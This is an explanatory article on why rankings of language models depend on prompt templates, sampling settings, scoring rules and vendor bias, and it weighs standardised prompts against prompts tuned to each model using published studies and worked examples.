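# Vendor bias, hallucination and prompt templates in comparisons of language models

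## What a comparison of language models measures

Language models are programs that take in text and produce more text, such as answers, summaries and computer code. The companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, are called vendors. A model family is a group of models from one vendor that share a lineage, such as the GPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen models. To choose between models, researchers, businesses and public bodies run several of them on the same task, usually a fixed set of questions called a benchmark, and rank them by score.

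Such a ranking can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Evaluators insert each question into a prompt template, a fixed text and layout that may suit one model better than another. Models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state as fact something false, invented or unsupported by the source they were given. They also sometimes abstain, declining to answer or saying they do not know, and the ranking can depend on how the scorer treats hallucinations and abstentions. Evaluators can also introduce vendor bias, because they choose which vendors' models to test and often use one vendor's model to grade the rest.

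### From one question to a ranking

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is among the simplest benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the vendors, describes four software libraries in its article *why benchmarking is hard*, yet each library puts these questions to a model differently.

The evaluation code first inserts the question into a prompt template. The template in OpenAI's simple-evals library includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line giving a letter from A to D. Groq's openbench uses nearly the same wording but omits the instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's gpt-oss code puts the question first and a request for the final letter last. One template in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness includes a request for step-by-step thinking but doesn't specify an answer format.

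A system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role, may precede the template. Evaluators who call a model directly can usually write their own, but a chat product or coding agent comes with one from its vendor, which the evaluator may never see. The same library can also send different system prompts to different vendors' models. The simple-evals library uses a single sentence for the models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long text for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

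Next, a server has to run the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the evaluator often rents access from a host, a company that only runs other companies' models. Epoch AI tested five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond at various hosts, with four runs each, and every model's score differed by host. Some hosts returned errors or cut replies short, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this test. One host never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model did equally well at all three levels of that setting.

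Sampling settings govern how the model picks each next word from the probabilities. The main one is temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher values it sometimes picks less likely ones. The default temperature is 0 in one of the four libraries, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the last. Evaluators cannot always set the same temperature for every model. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of hallucination in automatic program repair, notes that some vendors' interfaces give no effective control over it.

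A model answers in text, and a search pattern has to find the answer letter in it. If the pattern finds nothing, the model usually gets no credit, even if it knew the answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes this problem with MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Four prompt templates gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before reaching one. Messing excluded that template. Counting its cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance in the average score from 2.7% to 70%, even though the models were the same.

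Each question receives a score of one or zero. A zero can result from a confident wrong answer, an abstention, an unreadable reply or a host error. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly therefore have the same accuracy, even if one gave 40 false answers and the other gave 10 and abstained on 30.

The evaluator averages each model's ones and zeros and ranks the models by that average. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two things the average can measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of them. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

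The set-up of a test affects scores more on some benchmarks than on others. When Epoch AI changed the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, a single score near 77% has a standard error of about three points, so the differences were not significant, and repeated runs with the same set-up varied about as much. Vendors' published scores on this benchmark also match independent ones. The set-up had a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software using a harness, a program that sends the prompts, supplies tools and collects the outputs. Switching the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025.

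The whole chain is called the evaluation protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, includes in the protocol the choice of questions, the prompt format, the way the model is queried and the scoring. A score depends on both the model and the protocol. Leaving out the protocol, as in "Model A scores 80", is often harmless, but a ranking of models assumes that the protocol affects them all alike.

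### When a shared template changes the order

Giving every model the same template looks like enough to secure that. Whether it is depends on a quantity that a single run does not reveal. Messing writes a score as a sum of parts, and with the terms for individual questions, temperature and random noise left out, the sum is:

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction

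The model effect is how far a model scores above or below the mean across all templates. The prompt effect is how much a template raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction is the remaining part of a score, which arises because a template suits one model better than another. Messing counts different harnesses as different prompts, so for agents the prompt effect and the interaction include the harness.

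An invented example with two models and three templates shows what each term does.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 74 | 77 | 77 |
| Model B, harmless case | 76 | 70 | 73 | 73 |
| Model B, harmful case | 76 | 79 | 70 | 75 |

In the harmless case the overall mean is 75, and the model effects are +2 for A and −2 for B. The templates average 78, 72 and 75, so the prompt effects are +3, −3 and 0. These effects fully account for every score, so the interaction is zero throughout. For example, A's score on the first template is 75 + 2 + 3 = 80. Each model's scores vary by up to six points across templates, but A leads by four on every template, so an evaluator who used only one would still rank the models correctly.

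In the harmful case, B's scores are 76, 79 and 70. The overall mean is now 76, the model effects are +1 for A and −1 for B, and the prompt effects are +2, +0.5 and −2.5. For A on the second template, the first three terms give 76 + 1 + 0.5 = 77.5, but A scored 74, so the interaction is −3.5. For B on that template, it is +3.5. A leads by four points on the first template and seven on the third, but B leads by five on the second.

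Subtracting one model's score from the other's on the same template cancels the overall mean and the prompt effect. This leaves the difference in model effects, which is 2 here, plus the difference in interactions, which is −3.5 − 3.5 = −7 on the second template, for a total of −5. A small interaction only widens or narrows the gap between the models. The order flips when the interaction favours the weaker model by more than the difference in model effects, which happens most easily when the models are closely matched.

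Running the second template again would not expose the problem, because B would lead each time and the agreement between runs would look like reliability. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory (a method from educational testing for splitting scores into such components), makes the general point that consistency between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used. It also treats the choice of which prompts are admissible as a substantive decision. A's two-point lead in the harmful case is an average over three templates, and a different three might erase it.

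In real comparisons, the effect of a prompt can depend on the model. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares vision-language models and children on cognitive tasks, one system prompt raised the matrix reasoning score of the larger of two InternVL models by 12.7 points and lowered the smaller model's score by 20.3. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 prompts on six models and found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt, although the best prompts for one model were mostly a weak guide to the best prompts for another.

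With more than two models, "the order changed" needs a number. A rank correlation runs from −1, for exactly opposite rankings, to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau, the most common here, looks at every pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one template ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. Only one of the three pairs, A and B, changes order, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Swapping the top two of ten models, which form 45 pairs, gives (44 − 1) / 45 = 0.96, so tau can be high on a long leaderboard even when the winner changes. Spearman's rho, the other measure in use, correlates the rank positions and is 0.5 for the three-model example.

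### Two meanings of single-vendor bias

Authors use the phrase "single-vendor bias", or something close to it, for two separate faults.

Vendor bias arises when researchers test models from one vendor and draw conclusions about language models at large. *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025), which used OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o to work out the conditions a program needs to run correctly, acknowledges that its results are biased in this respect because other vendors' models might do much better or worse. Heavy reliance on one vendor is common. According to *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), GPT models dominate in every field among papers on AI-assisted systematic reviews that name a model family. The choice of model can greatly affect the results. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models rate the same texts on a range of qualities. Differences between the texts accounted for only 13% of the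 variance in integrity ratings, and most of the rest reflected which model did the rating.

The other fault is a test or grader that favours one vendor's models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 source texts per language pair, then translate all three sets and grade the translations. Every model ranked itself first. For translation from four languages into English, Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.12 (1 is best), while Gemini gave it 1.56 and GPT-4.1 gave it 1.78. Some of the advantage remained when an independent metric did the grading, so part of it came from the source texts, but it was larger when the model both wrote and graded the test. The study measured each model's bias against results from the other two, which may also be biased, so the figures show relative self-preference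 rather than how far a model's results are from the truth.

Testing models from more vendors fixes the first fault but not the second. Xu and colleagues compared models from three vendors, and the winner still depended on who did the writing. Helping to build a test can even lower the scores of a vendor's own models. Some benchmarks drop the questions that too many models on a panel answer correctly. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) found that when one line of models filled half the panel for the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, that line's other models scored slightly worse than they did with a more varied panel. This is presumably because related models do well on the same questions, which the benchmark then drops.

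### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists classified such problems long before language models existed, and Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies their scheme to research on these models. A study has internal validity if an observed difference comes from what the researcher varied rather than from something that varied alongside it. It has construct validity if its measure matches the concept it stands for, external validity if its result holds beyond the particular study, and statistical-conclusion validity if the analysis of the data supports the inference.

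Prompt templates can damage all four kinds of validity. If each model receives a different system prompt, a gap between two models may be a gap between two prompts, which is an internal failure. A template that causes a model to get the answer format wrong measures format-following instead of the knowledge the evaluator meant to measure, which is a failure of construct validity. A ranking from one template may not extend to others. Adding questions narrows the reported margin of error but does not reduce the statistical uncertainty from using one template, so the score may be off by more than that margin. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, with 17 models under six harnesses. The published margins separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard. Once Messing counted the choice of tasks and harness as sources of error, the intervals overlapped for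 all 16.

Hallucination is mainly a problem of construct validity. Accuracy measures how often a model is right, but it is a poor guide to how far a user can trust what the model asserts, because it does not separate false answers from abstentions. Generalising from one vendor's models is a failure of external validity, whereas a grader that gives higher scores to its own model family's style is a failure of construct validity, because the scores then partly reflect something other than quality. Researchers seem to notice construct threats more readily than external ones. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) maps the threats reported in software-engineering research that uses language models. Construct validity takes the largest share and external validity appears much less often, though the paper warns against reading these counts as a measure of which danger is greater.

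The four kinds of validity can also conflict. Using one template for all models protects internal validity, because the prompt no longer varies with the model. But it may reduce construct validity if the evaluator wants to know what each model is capable of and the template suits one of them poorly. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders, but how strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

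## The case for giving every model the same prompt

The strictest way to standardise prompts is to write one template for each task and send it to every model. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argued for this in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford University. Until then, published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and some prominent models had no task in common. Even when two vendors used the same task, one might have trained its model on it while the other only gave its model a prompt. The researchers tested 30 models from 12 organisations with the same prompts and raised the coverage to 96%.

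Liang and colleagues want to rank language models themselves, as opposed to systems that someone has built around them for one task. A carefully worked prompt is part of such a system, so a comparison of models has to hold the prompt fixed. They found that the details of a prompt could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. A gap between two models with different prompts might therefore be due mostly to the prompts.

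A common template also removes a choice that an evaluator could use, knowingly or not, to favour one model. Suppose two models are equally good, and each one's score varies across templates, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. An evaluator tries five templates on the first model and reports the best score, but tries only one on the second. On average, the first model will appear 2.3 points better, or 3.1 points better if the evaluator tries ten templates on it. This can happen without cheating, since developers may have tried more prompts on their own model than on a rival's.

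A more practical reason is that using one template saves money and computing time. The 2022 HELM evaluation took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Running everything with five templates would have taken roughly five times as much. Once a template is public, anyone can also test a new model with it and compare the result with the old scores.

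Liang and colleagues chose simple, generic prompts to encourage vendors to build models that respond reliably to plain instructions, without "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that responds badly to an ordinary instruction has a weakness that its score should reflect. They conceded that more sophisticated prompting would raise scores and might change the findings, and that particular prompts may suit some models better than others.

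### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) applied the argument to MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. They complained that vendors used different prompting methods to get their MMLU scores and often disclosed too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test. One of their examples was Google's launch of Gemini Ultra.

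Google's 2023 *Gemini* report gave Ultra an MMLU score of 90.04%, the first above the 89.8% estimated for human experts, and put the previous best, GPT-4's, at 86.4%. The two scores came from different prompting methods. GPT-4 was tested with five-shot prompting, in which five solved questions come before the one the model has to answer. Ultra reasoned through each question 32 times, and if enough of the answers agreed, Google counted the majority answer. Otherwise, Google used the answer Ultra gave without any reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement for each model using a separate set of validation questions.

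The same report gives both models' scores under matched methods in a table and an appendix. Google ran GPT-4 itself to get these scores, except for the five-shot score, which came from OpenAI.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Most likely answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 reasoning chains | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
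| 32 reasoning chains, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

Gemini Ultra's apparent lead of 3.6 points came from comparing its score in the bottom row with GPT-4's in the top row. Mai and Liang were right that this was not a controlled comparison, and requiring the same method for both models would have prevented it.

Requiring the same method for both models would still not have determined which one won. GPT-4 led under three of the four methods, but the fallback, which Google had devised, added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's. Standardising stops an evaluator from choosing a separate method for each model, but a vendor can still choose the shared method on which its own model does best.

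### How far favourable prompts can move a ranking

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how much an evaluator could gain by choosing prompts freely. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find other texts with a similar meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text, though they don't write answers as chat models do. MTEB, the main public leaderboard for embedding models, uses a single prompt for each task, which the model's developer can supply.

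The study covered six open-weight models, each with at most 0.6 billion parameters, on 11 tasks. Three language models wrote the prompts, leaving about 40 per task once near-duplicates were removed. With the default prompts, bge-small ranked last. It ranked first when it was given its best prompt on every task and the other models were given their worst. The same procedure could put any of the six models first.

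This is an upper limit, because one party set every prompt. On a public leaderboard, developers choose prompts only for their own models, although a company that publishes its own comparison controls the prompts for every model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also tried a milder version in which one model received its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. The larger bge-large then rose from fifth place to third.

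Most models' published scores, obtained with the default prompts, were above the median of their scores across the 40 or so prompts, so a user with an ordinary prompt should expect lower scores. On some tasks, however, the default prompt gave the bge models some of their lowest scores. For a typical task, the standard deviation across prompts was 2% to 6% of a model's average score, but for a few combinations of bge model and task it was 30% to 45%. The study shows that a ranking can be open to manipulation even when prompts usually have a modest effect, but it cannot show whether large chat models are as sensitive.

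### One test, three implementations

A common prompt prevents this kind of selection only if evaluators agree on which prompt to use. In 2023 they did not agree even for MMLU, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, ran a public leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA models scored far below the figures in Meta's paper. To find out why, the company tested eight models with three versions of the MMLU code: UC Berkeley's original, HELM's version, and the version in EleutherAI's library, which the leaderboard used.

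The prompts were nearly the same. EleutherAI's left out the opening line that names the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's next word and gave credit if the correct letter had the highest probability, even if the model would have written some other word. HELM let the model write and gave credit only if it wrote the correct letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

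| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

All eight models were tested the same way within each column, yet LLaMA-65B comes first in two columns and Falcon-40B in the third. LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower with EleutherAI's code than with the original, and Falcon-40B only three points lower, while the three weakest models each scored at least seven points higher. Kendall's tau is 0.64 between the original and EleutherAI rankings and 0.86 between the original and HELM rankings. The only pairs that changed order between the original and HELM involve models that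 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Hugging Face took this as an argument for open, shared evaluation code, because an MMLU score means almost nothing without the code that produced it. It considered using the version with the highest average, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. It thought this was the original version, although HELM's average over these eight models is slightly higher, at 42.6% against 42.3%. It also worried that limiting a model to the four answer letters might help weak models too much. The leaderboard stayed with EleutherAI's library, whose contributors had rewritten its MMLU test to match the original. Hugging Face then had to run all the models again.

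### The standard prompt today

Independent evaluators still follow the same principle. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, as of November 2026, Artificial Analysis promises "identical conditions" for all models, with clear instructions, no solved examples and published templates. Vals AI's *Methodology* describes a fixed harness for comparing models, so that differences in score come from the models and not from the software around them.

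The conditions are less uniform than these statements suggest. Artificial Analysis sets the temperature to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the vendor recommends another value, and it sets each reasoning model's output limit to the maximum its vendor allows. Vals AI acknowledges that the error bars on its single-run benchmarks don't account for variation between prompts.

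Standards also change over time. Stanford CRFM's HELM used five solved examples in 2022 and again for its MMLU leaderboard. The centre's later leaderboard, *HELM Arabic* (2025), dropped the examples because all the models it tested had been trained to follow instructions.

"The standard prompt" also differs between evaluators at any one time, as it did across the four libraries that Epoch AI compared on GPQA-Diamond. An evaluator who uses one library's prompt for every model has followed the rule, but the scores are not strictly comparable with those of an evaluator who used another library's prompt.

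It is less clear how much this matters. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures and found no significant difference. It concludes that the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks, and more when a model works as an agent. That seems plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it. The test had so few questions that it could easily miss a real difference of three or four points, which is enough to reorder closely matched models. Because it covered only gpt-oss, it also cannot show whether a template suits one vendor's models better than another's, which is what would change a ranking.

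Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

### Identical wording and equal treatment

The main objection to a common template is that the same wording can test one model fairly and another poorly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it gives little evidence of what the model could do with a suitable one. *Structured Prompting Enables More* (2025), which argues for tuning prompts, similarly says of public leaderboards that a single fixed prompt measures performance under one particular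 way of calling the model.

Mai and Liang ran into this problem with HELM when they tried to give every model the same MMLU prompt. Anthropic's interface for the Claude 2 models accepted only prompts laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, so they had to rewrite the prompt. The Claude 3 models accepted the original prompt but replied in full sentences. HELM's scoring required a single letter, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with only a letter.

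Without that change, HELM would have marked correct answers as wrong. Its prompt relied on the model to infer the format from five examples. Few people would question a chat assistant that way, so it is hard to see a wrong format as a failure to follow an ordinary instruction. The plain instructions that Artificial Analysis now uses are a better test of whether a model can do what an ordinary user asks.

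Mai and Liang also compared their HELM scores with those the vendors had reported for 25 models. All eight closed models scored lower on HELM, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 open-weight models, 13 scored slightly higher, and only Mistral 7B scored more than 0.2 points lower. These differences changed the ranking, with Claude 2.1 falling from sixth by the vendors' figures to eleventh on HELM.

A supporter of common prompts would say that the vendors of closed models had used methods that inflated their models' scores, and that HELM removed this advantage. A critic would say that HELM's template suited those models less well. The scores fit either explanation, and both may be partly true.

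Sometimes the template is clearly to blame for a low score. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit unless the answer appears in a set format. Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 each averaged 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often got the format wrong. A uniform rule can also exclude models. For *HELM Arabic*, Stanford CRFM switched off extended reasoning wherever it could and left out every model where it couldn't. Closed models also have settings that no outside evaluator can equalise.

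Defenders reply that readers can at least see how a fixed rule was applied. HELM publishes every prompt and response, and Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the benchmarks it runs. A reader can look up why Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% and disregard the result. If each model had its own prompt, the reader would also need to know how much effort the evaluator had put into each prompt. Even if evaluators recorded every prompt they tried, as the International Network recommends, the reader would still have to judge whether they had searched equally thoroughly for every model.

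This is a good reply to the charge of hidden favouritism, but publishing a template does not make its effects easy to see. A template that lowers one model's score by three points still produces a believable score, whereas a score below chance is obviously wrong. The fault in Hugging Face's leaderboard was noticed because Meta had published a much higher figure for the same models. Such checks also depend on someone continuing to run the tests. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM's leaderboards have taken no new evaluations since June 2026, and HELM's software may stop working with some models as vendors change their interfaces.

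Avoiding favouritism requires the evaluator to follow the same rule for every model, but that rule can allow differently worded prompts. In the example of two equally good models, the first appeared 2.3 points better because it had five attempts and the second had one. If both have five attempts and the evaluator reports the best score of each, the expected advantage disappears. Epoch AI is wary of customising the harness for each model because evaluators may end up fitting it to the test itself. It considers a standard harness usually enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do.

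## The case for tuning the prompt to each model

A company that chooses a model for its own software will rarely keep the prompt from the benchmark. It will rework the prompt until the model does the job well, so it needs to know how the models compare with reworked prompts. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP and Stanford University, makes this argument. It calls a test with one fixed prompt "model-centric", because only the model varies. In an "application-centric" test, the evaluator can also improve the prompt.

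Yifan Mai, who co-wrote the study, had argued in 2024 for a standard MMLU prompt. The two positions are compatible because HELM ranks models on their own, while a buyer is choosing one to build a system around.

The buyer could save effort by comparing the models with a common prompt and tuning only the winner, but this could reject a model that would have gained more from tuning. In the harmful case of the invented three-template example, Model A's best score is 80 and Model B's is 79. A buyer who saw only the second template would have chosen B and ended up one point worse off after tuning. That loss is small, but it would be larger if the models' best scores were further apart.

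The argument for tuning the prompt to each model holds only if every model gets the same tuning effort and the buyer intends to tune prompts too. Someone who types ordinary requests into a chat assistant never tunes prompts, so a score from an ordinary prompt is more informative for them.

### How the vendors' advice differs

Vendors recommend different kinds of prompt, so a common template cannot follow all their advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends using XML tags (paired labels in angle brackets) to separate instructions, background and data in prompts that mix them. It also recommends putting long documents near the top and writing instructions as numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* favours shorter prompts that describe the desired result and let the model choose how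 to reach it. It warns that detailed instructions written for earlier models can add noise or make the answers mechanical.

Vendors also differ on solved examples and sampling settings. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, an undated general guide to Gemini, recommends always including examples, and even dropping the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Artificial Analysis gives no examples to any model. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, since lower values may cause looping or worse answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. An evaluator who wants to set the temperature to zero for every model would therefore go against Google's advice for Gemini 3 and could not do it for GPT-6 Astra.

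A template can also omit something that only one model needs. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than OpenAI's earlier models to stop and ask for clarification, and OpenAI offers developers instructions that discourage this. A benchmark that allows only one reply would count a clarifying question as a failure. A template that omits those instructions might therefore lower GPT-6 Astra's score but not a rival's.

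Advice also differs between models from the same vendor. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* says GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions on how to do a task, which seems to conflict with the company's advice for GPT-5.5. Anthropic publishes separate guides for most of its current models and tells developers to retest a technique measured on one model before applying it to another. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

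Anthropic measured no loss on its coding evaluations after that cut, a result that counts partly against both sides. Most of a prompt written for older models had become unnecessary, so a tuned prompt can go out of date. But the newer models did equally well with and without the extra text, so the outdated prompt had done no harm that Anthropic could measure. Vendors' guides contain few such figures, so although they are good evidence that vendors expect prompts to matter, they are weak evidence that following the advice would change a ranking.

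### How prompt optimisation works

Tuning a prompt by hand for every model is slow, and the result depends on who does it. Prompt optimisation replaces manual tuning with an automatic search.

The evaluator first divides the questions into a training set, a validation set and a test set. An optimiser, often another language model, receives the current prompt and the tested model's answers to some training questions, and proposes a new prompt. The tested model then answers the validation questions with it. If the score is higher than before, the new prompt replaces the old one. After a fixed number of rounds the search stops, and the model answers the test questions once with the surviving prompt:

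tuned prompt for model M = the candidate with M's highest validation score

tuned score of model M = M's average score on the test questions with that prompt

The prompt search must not use the test questions. The winning prompt's validation score is partly due to luck, so the prompt will usually score lower on new questions.

For each model and dataset, Sadjoli and colleagues ran eight rounds of three proposals. They based each proposal on five training questions and checked it on up to 100 validation questions. GPT-4o was the optimiser for all the models. One success was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose scorer takes the last whole number in a reply as the answer. Asked how many trees a man has left, a model they call Model D correctly worked out 91 but ended its reply with "after 10 years", so the scorer recorded 10. The optimised prompt included an instruction to highlight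 the final answer at the end, and the scorer then recorded 91.

Some optimisers search for examples as well as instructions. A common method is to run the model on the training questions, collect the ones it gets right, try random sets of them in the prompt and keep the set with the best validation score. More elaborate methods search over instructions and examples together.

### Five models before and after tuning

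Sadjoli and colleagues tested three closed and two open-weight models from 2024, and kept the models' names confidential. They used three public datasets and five from SAP's business, whose tasks included extracting data from delivery notes and answering questions about the company's products. For each dataset, they calculated Kendall's tau between the model rankings with the original prompts and with tuned instructions.

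| Dataset | Test questions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 |
| Text-to-SQL | 56 | 0.00 |
| Digital assistant routing | 158 | 0.95 |
| Copilot help documents | 61 | 0.53 |
| Copilot consultancy | 74 | −0.40 |
| Delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |
| Mean | | 0.23 |

A mean of 0.23 implies that only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. The winner often changed too. On GSM8K, Model D, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, rose from joint third (81.3%) to first (93.0%). On the consultancy questions, Model C led by six points before tuning and came last afterwards.

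These are large changes, but some of the original rankings meant little. Five models form only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent models lowers tau by 0.2. On OpenbookQA, a science test, four of the models scored between 95.0% and 97.4% before tuning, and all five scored between 94.8% and 97.2% afterward, so the negative tau there mostly reflects changes in order among nearly tied models. The original GSM8K scores were within 4.3 points of one another, and each had a standard error of about two points because it was based on 300 questions. Four of SAP's own datasets had fewer than 100 test questions.

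The Text-to-SQL dataset has only 56 questions, and the researchers tested on all of them, including those they had set aside for tuning. In the study's appendix, three of the four MMLU columns repeat the GSM8K scores, so readers cannot check the MMLU tau.

Some of the biggest gains came from correcting the form of the answer. Model B's score on the delivery notes rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, passing those of Models A and C, after the new prompt fixed a fault that had made it return empty values. Supporters of tuning can fairly say that any buyer would have fixed this before using the model, but a clearer prompt shared by all the models might have fixed it too.

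The choice of optimiser is a more serious weakness. GPT-4o guided the search for every model and also graded the answers on the two Copilot datasets. Its prompts did not suit all the models equally. When the search covered examples as well as instructions, it produced an MMLU prompt that didn't clearly mark the solved questions as examples. Model E answered those questions again before reaching the real one, and the scorer took its first answer. A low score after tuning may therefore mean that GPT-4o was bad at writing prompts for that model.

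The researchers also ran each search only once, so they could not tell how much of a change in rank came from chance in the search. None of the five models was a reasoning model.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, again including Mai, named their six models in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) and included one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3 Mini. They compared HELM's standard prompts for seven benchmarks with four alternatives from DSPy, a software library for building and optimising prompts. The first alternative put HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout, and the second added a request to reason step by step. The other two used optimisers, one of which searched for examples and the other for both examples and instructions.

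When each model used whichever of these prompts worked best for it, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini had led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3%, but with the best prompts Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4%.

| Prompt | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 77.1% | 76.3% | o3 Mini by 0.8 |
| Same instruction, DSPy layout | 78.4% | 77.7% | o3 Mini by 0.7 |
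| Step-by-step reasoning | 76.2% | 79.7% | Claude by 3.5 |
| Optimised examples | 76.5% | 80.1% | Claude by 3.6 |
| Optimised examples and instructions | 76.1% | 80.6% | Claude by 4.5 |

Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the two models' intervals overlap before and after tuning. Because both models answered the same questions, a paired test could detect a smaller gap than the separate intervals suggest. The study reports such tests for differences between prompts but not between models.

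Reporting 78.4% for o3 Mini also breaks the rule that the test questions should play no part in choosing the prompt. That score came from an unoptimised prompt, and the model scored about two points lower on the final prompt from each optimiser. Only someone who had seen the test scores could have known to choose the unoptimised prompt. Choosing each model's best result in this way inflates all the scores, most of all for models whose scores vary most between prompts.

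Validation did not always lead to a good prompt either. On MMLU-Pro the optimisers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, so each validation answer changed the score by almost three points. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with the prompt found by searching over examples and instructions, eight points below its score with HELM's prompt.

Step-by-step reasoning brought most of the improvement. The average score across models and benchmarks rose from 60.5% with HELM's prompt to 61.4% with the new layout and 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning. The optimisers added another 0.1 points. When Aali and colleagues removed the reasoning from the optimised prompts on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Qwen3 4B's average fell from 21.7% to 8.7% and GPT-4o's from 26.8% to 19.9%.

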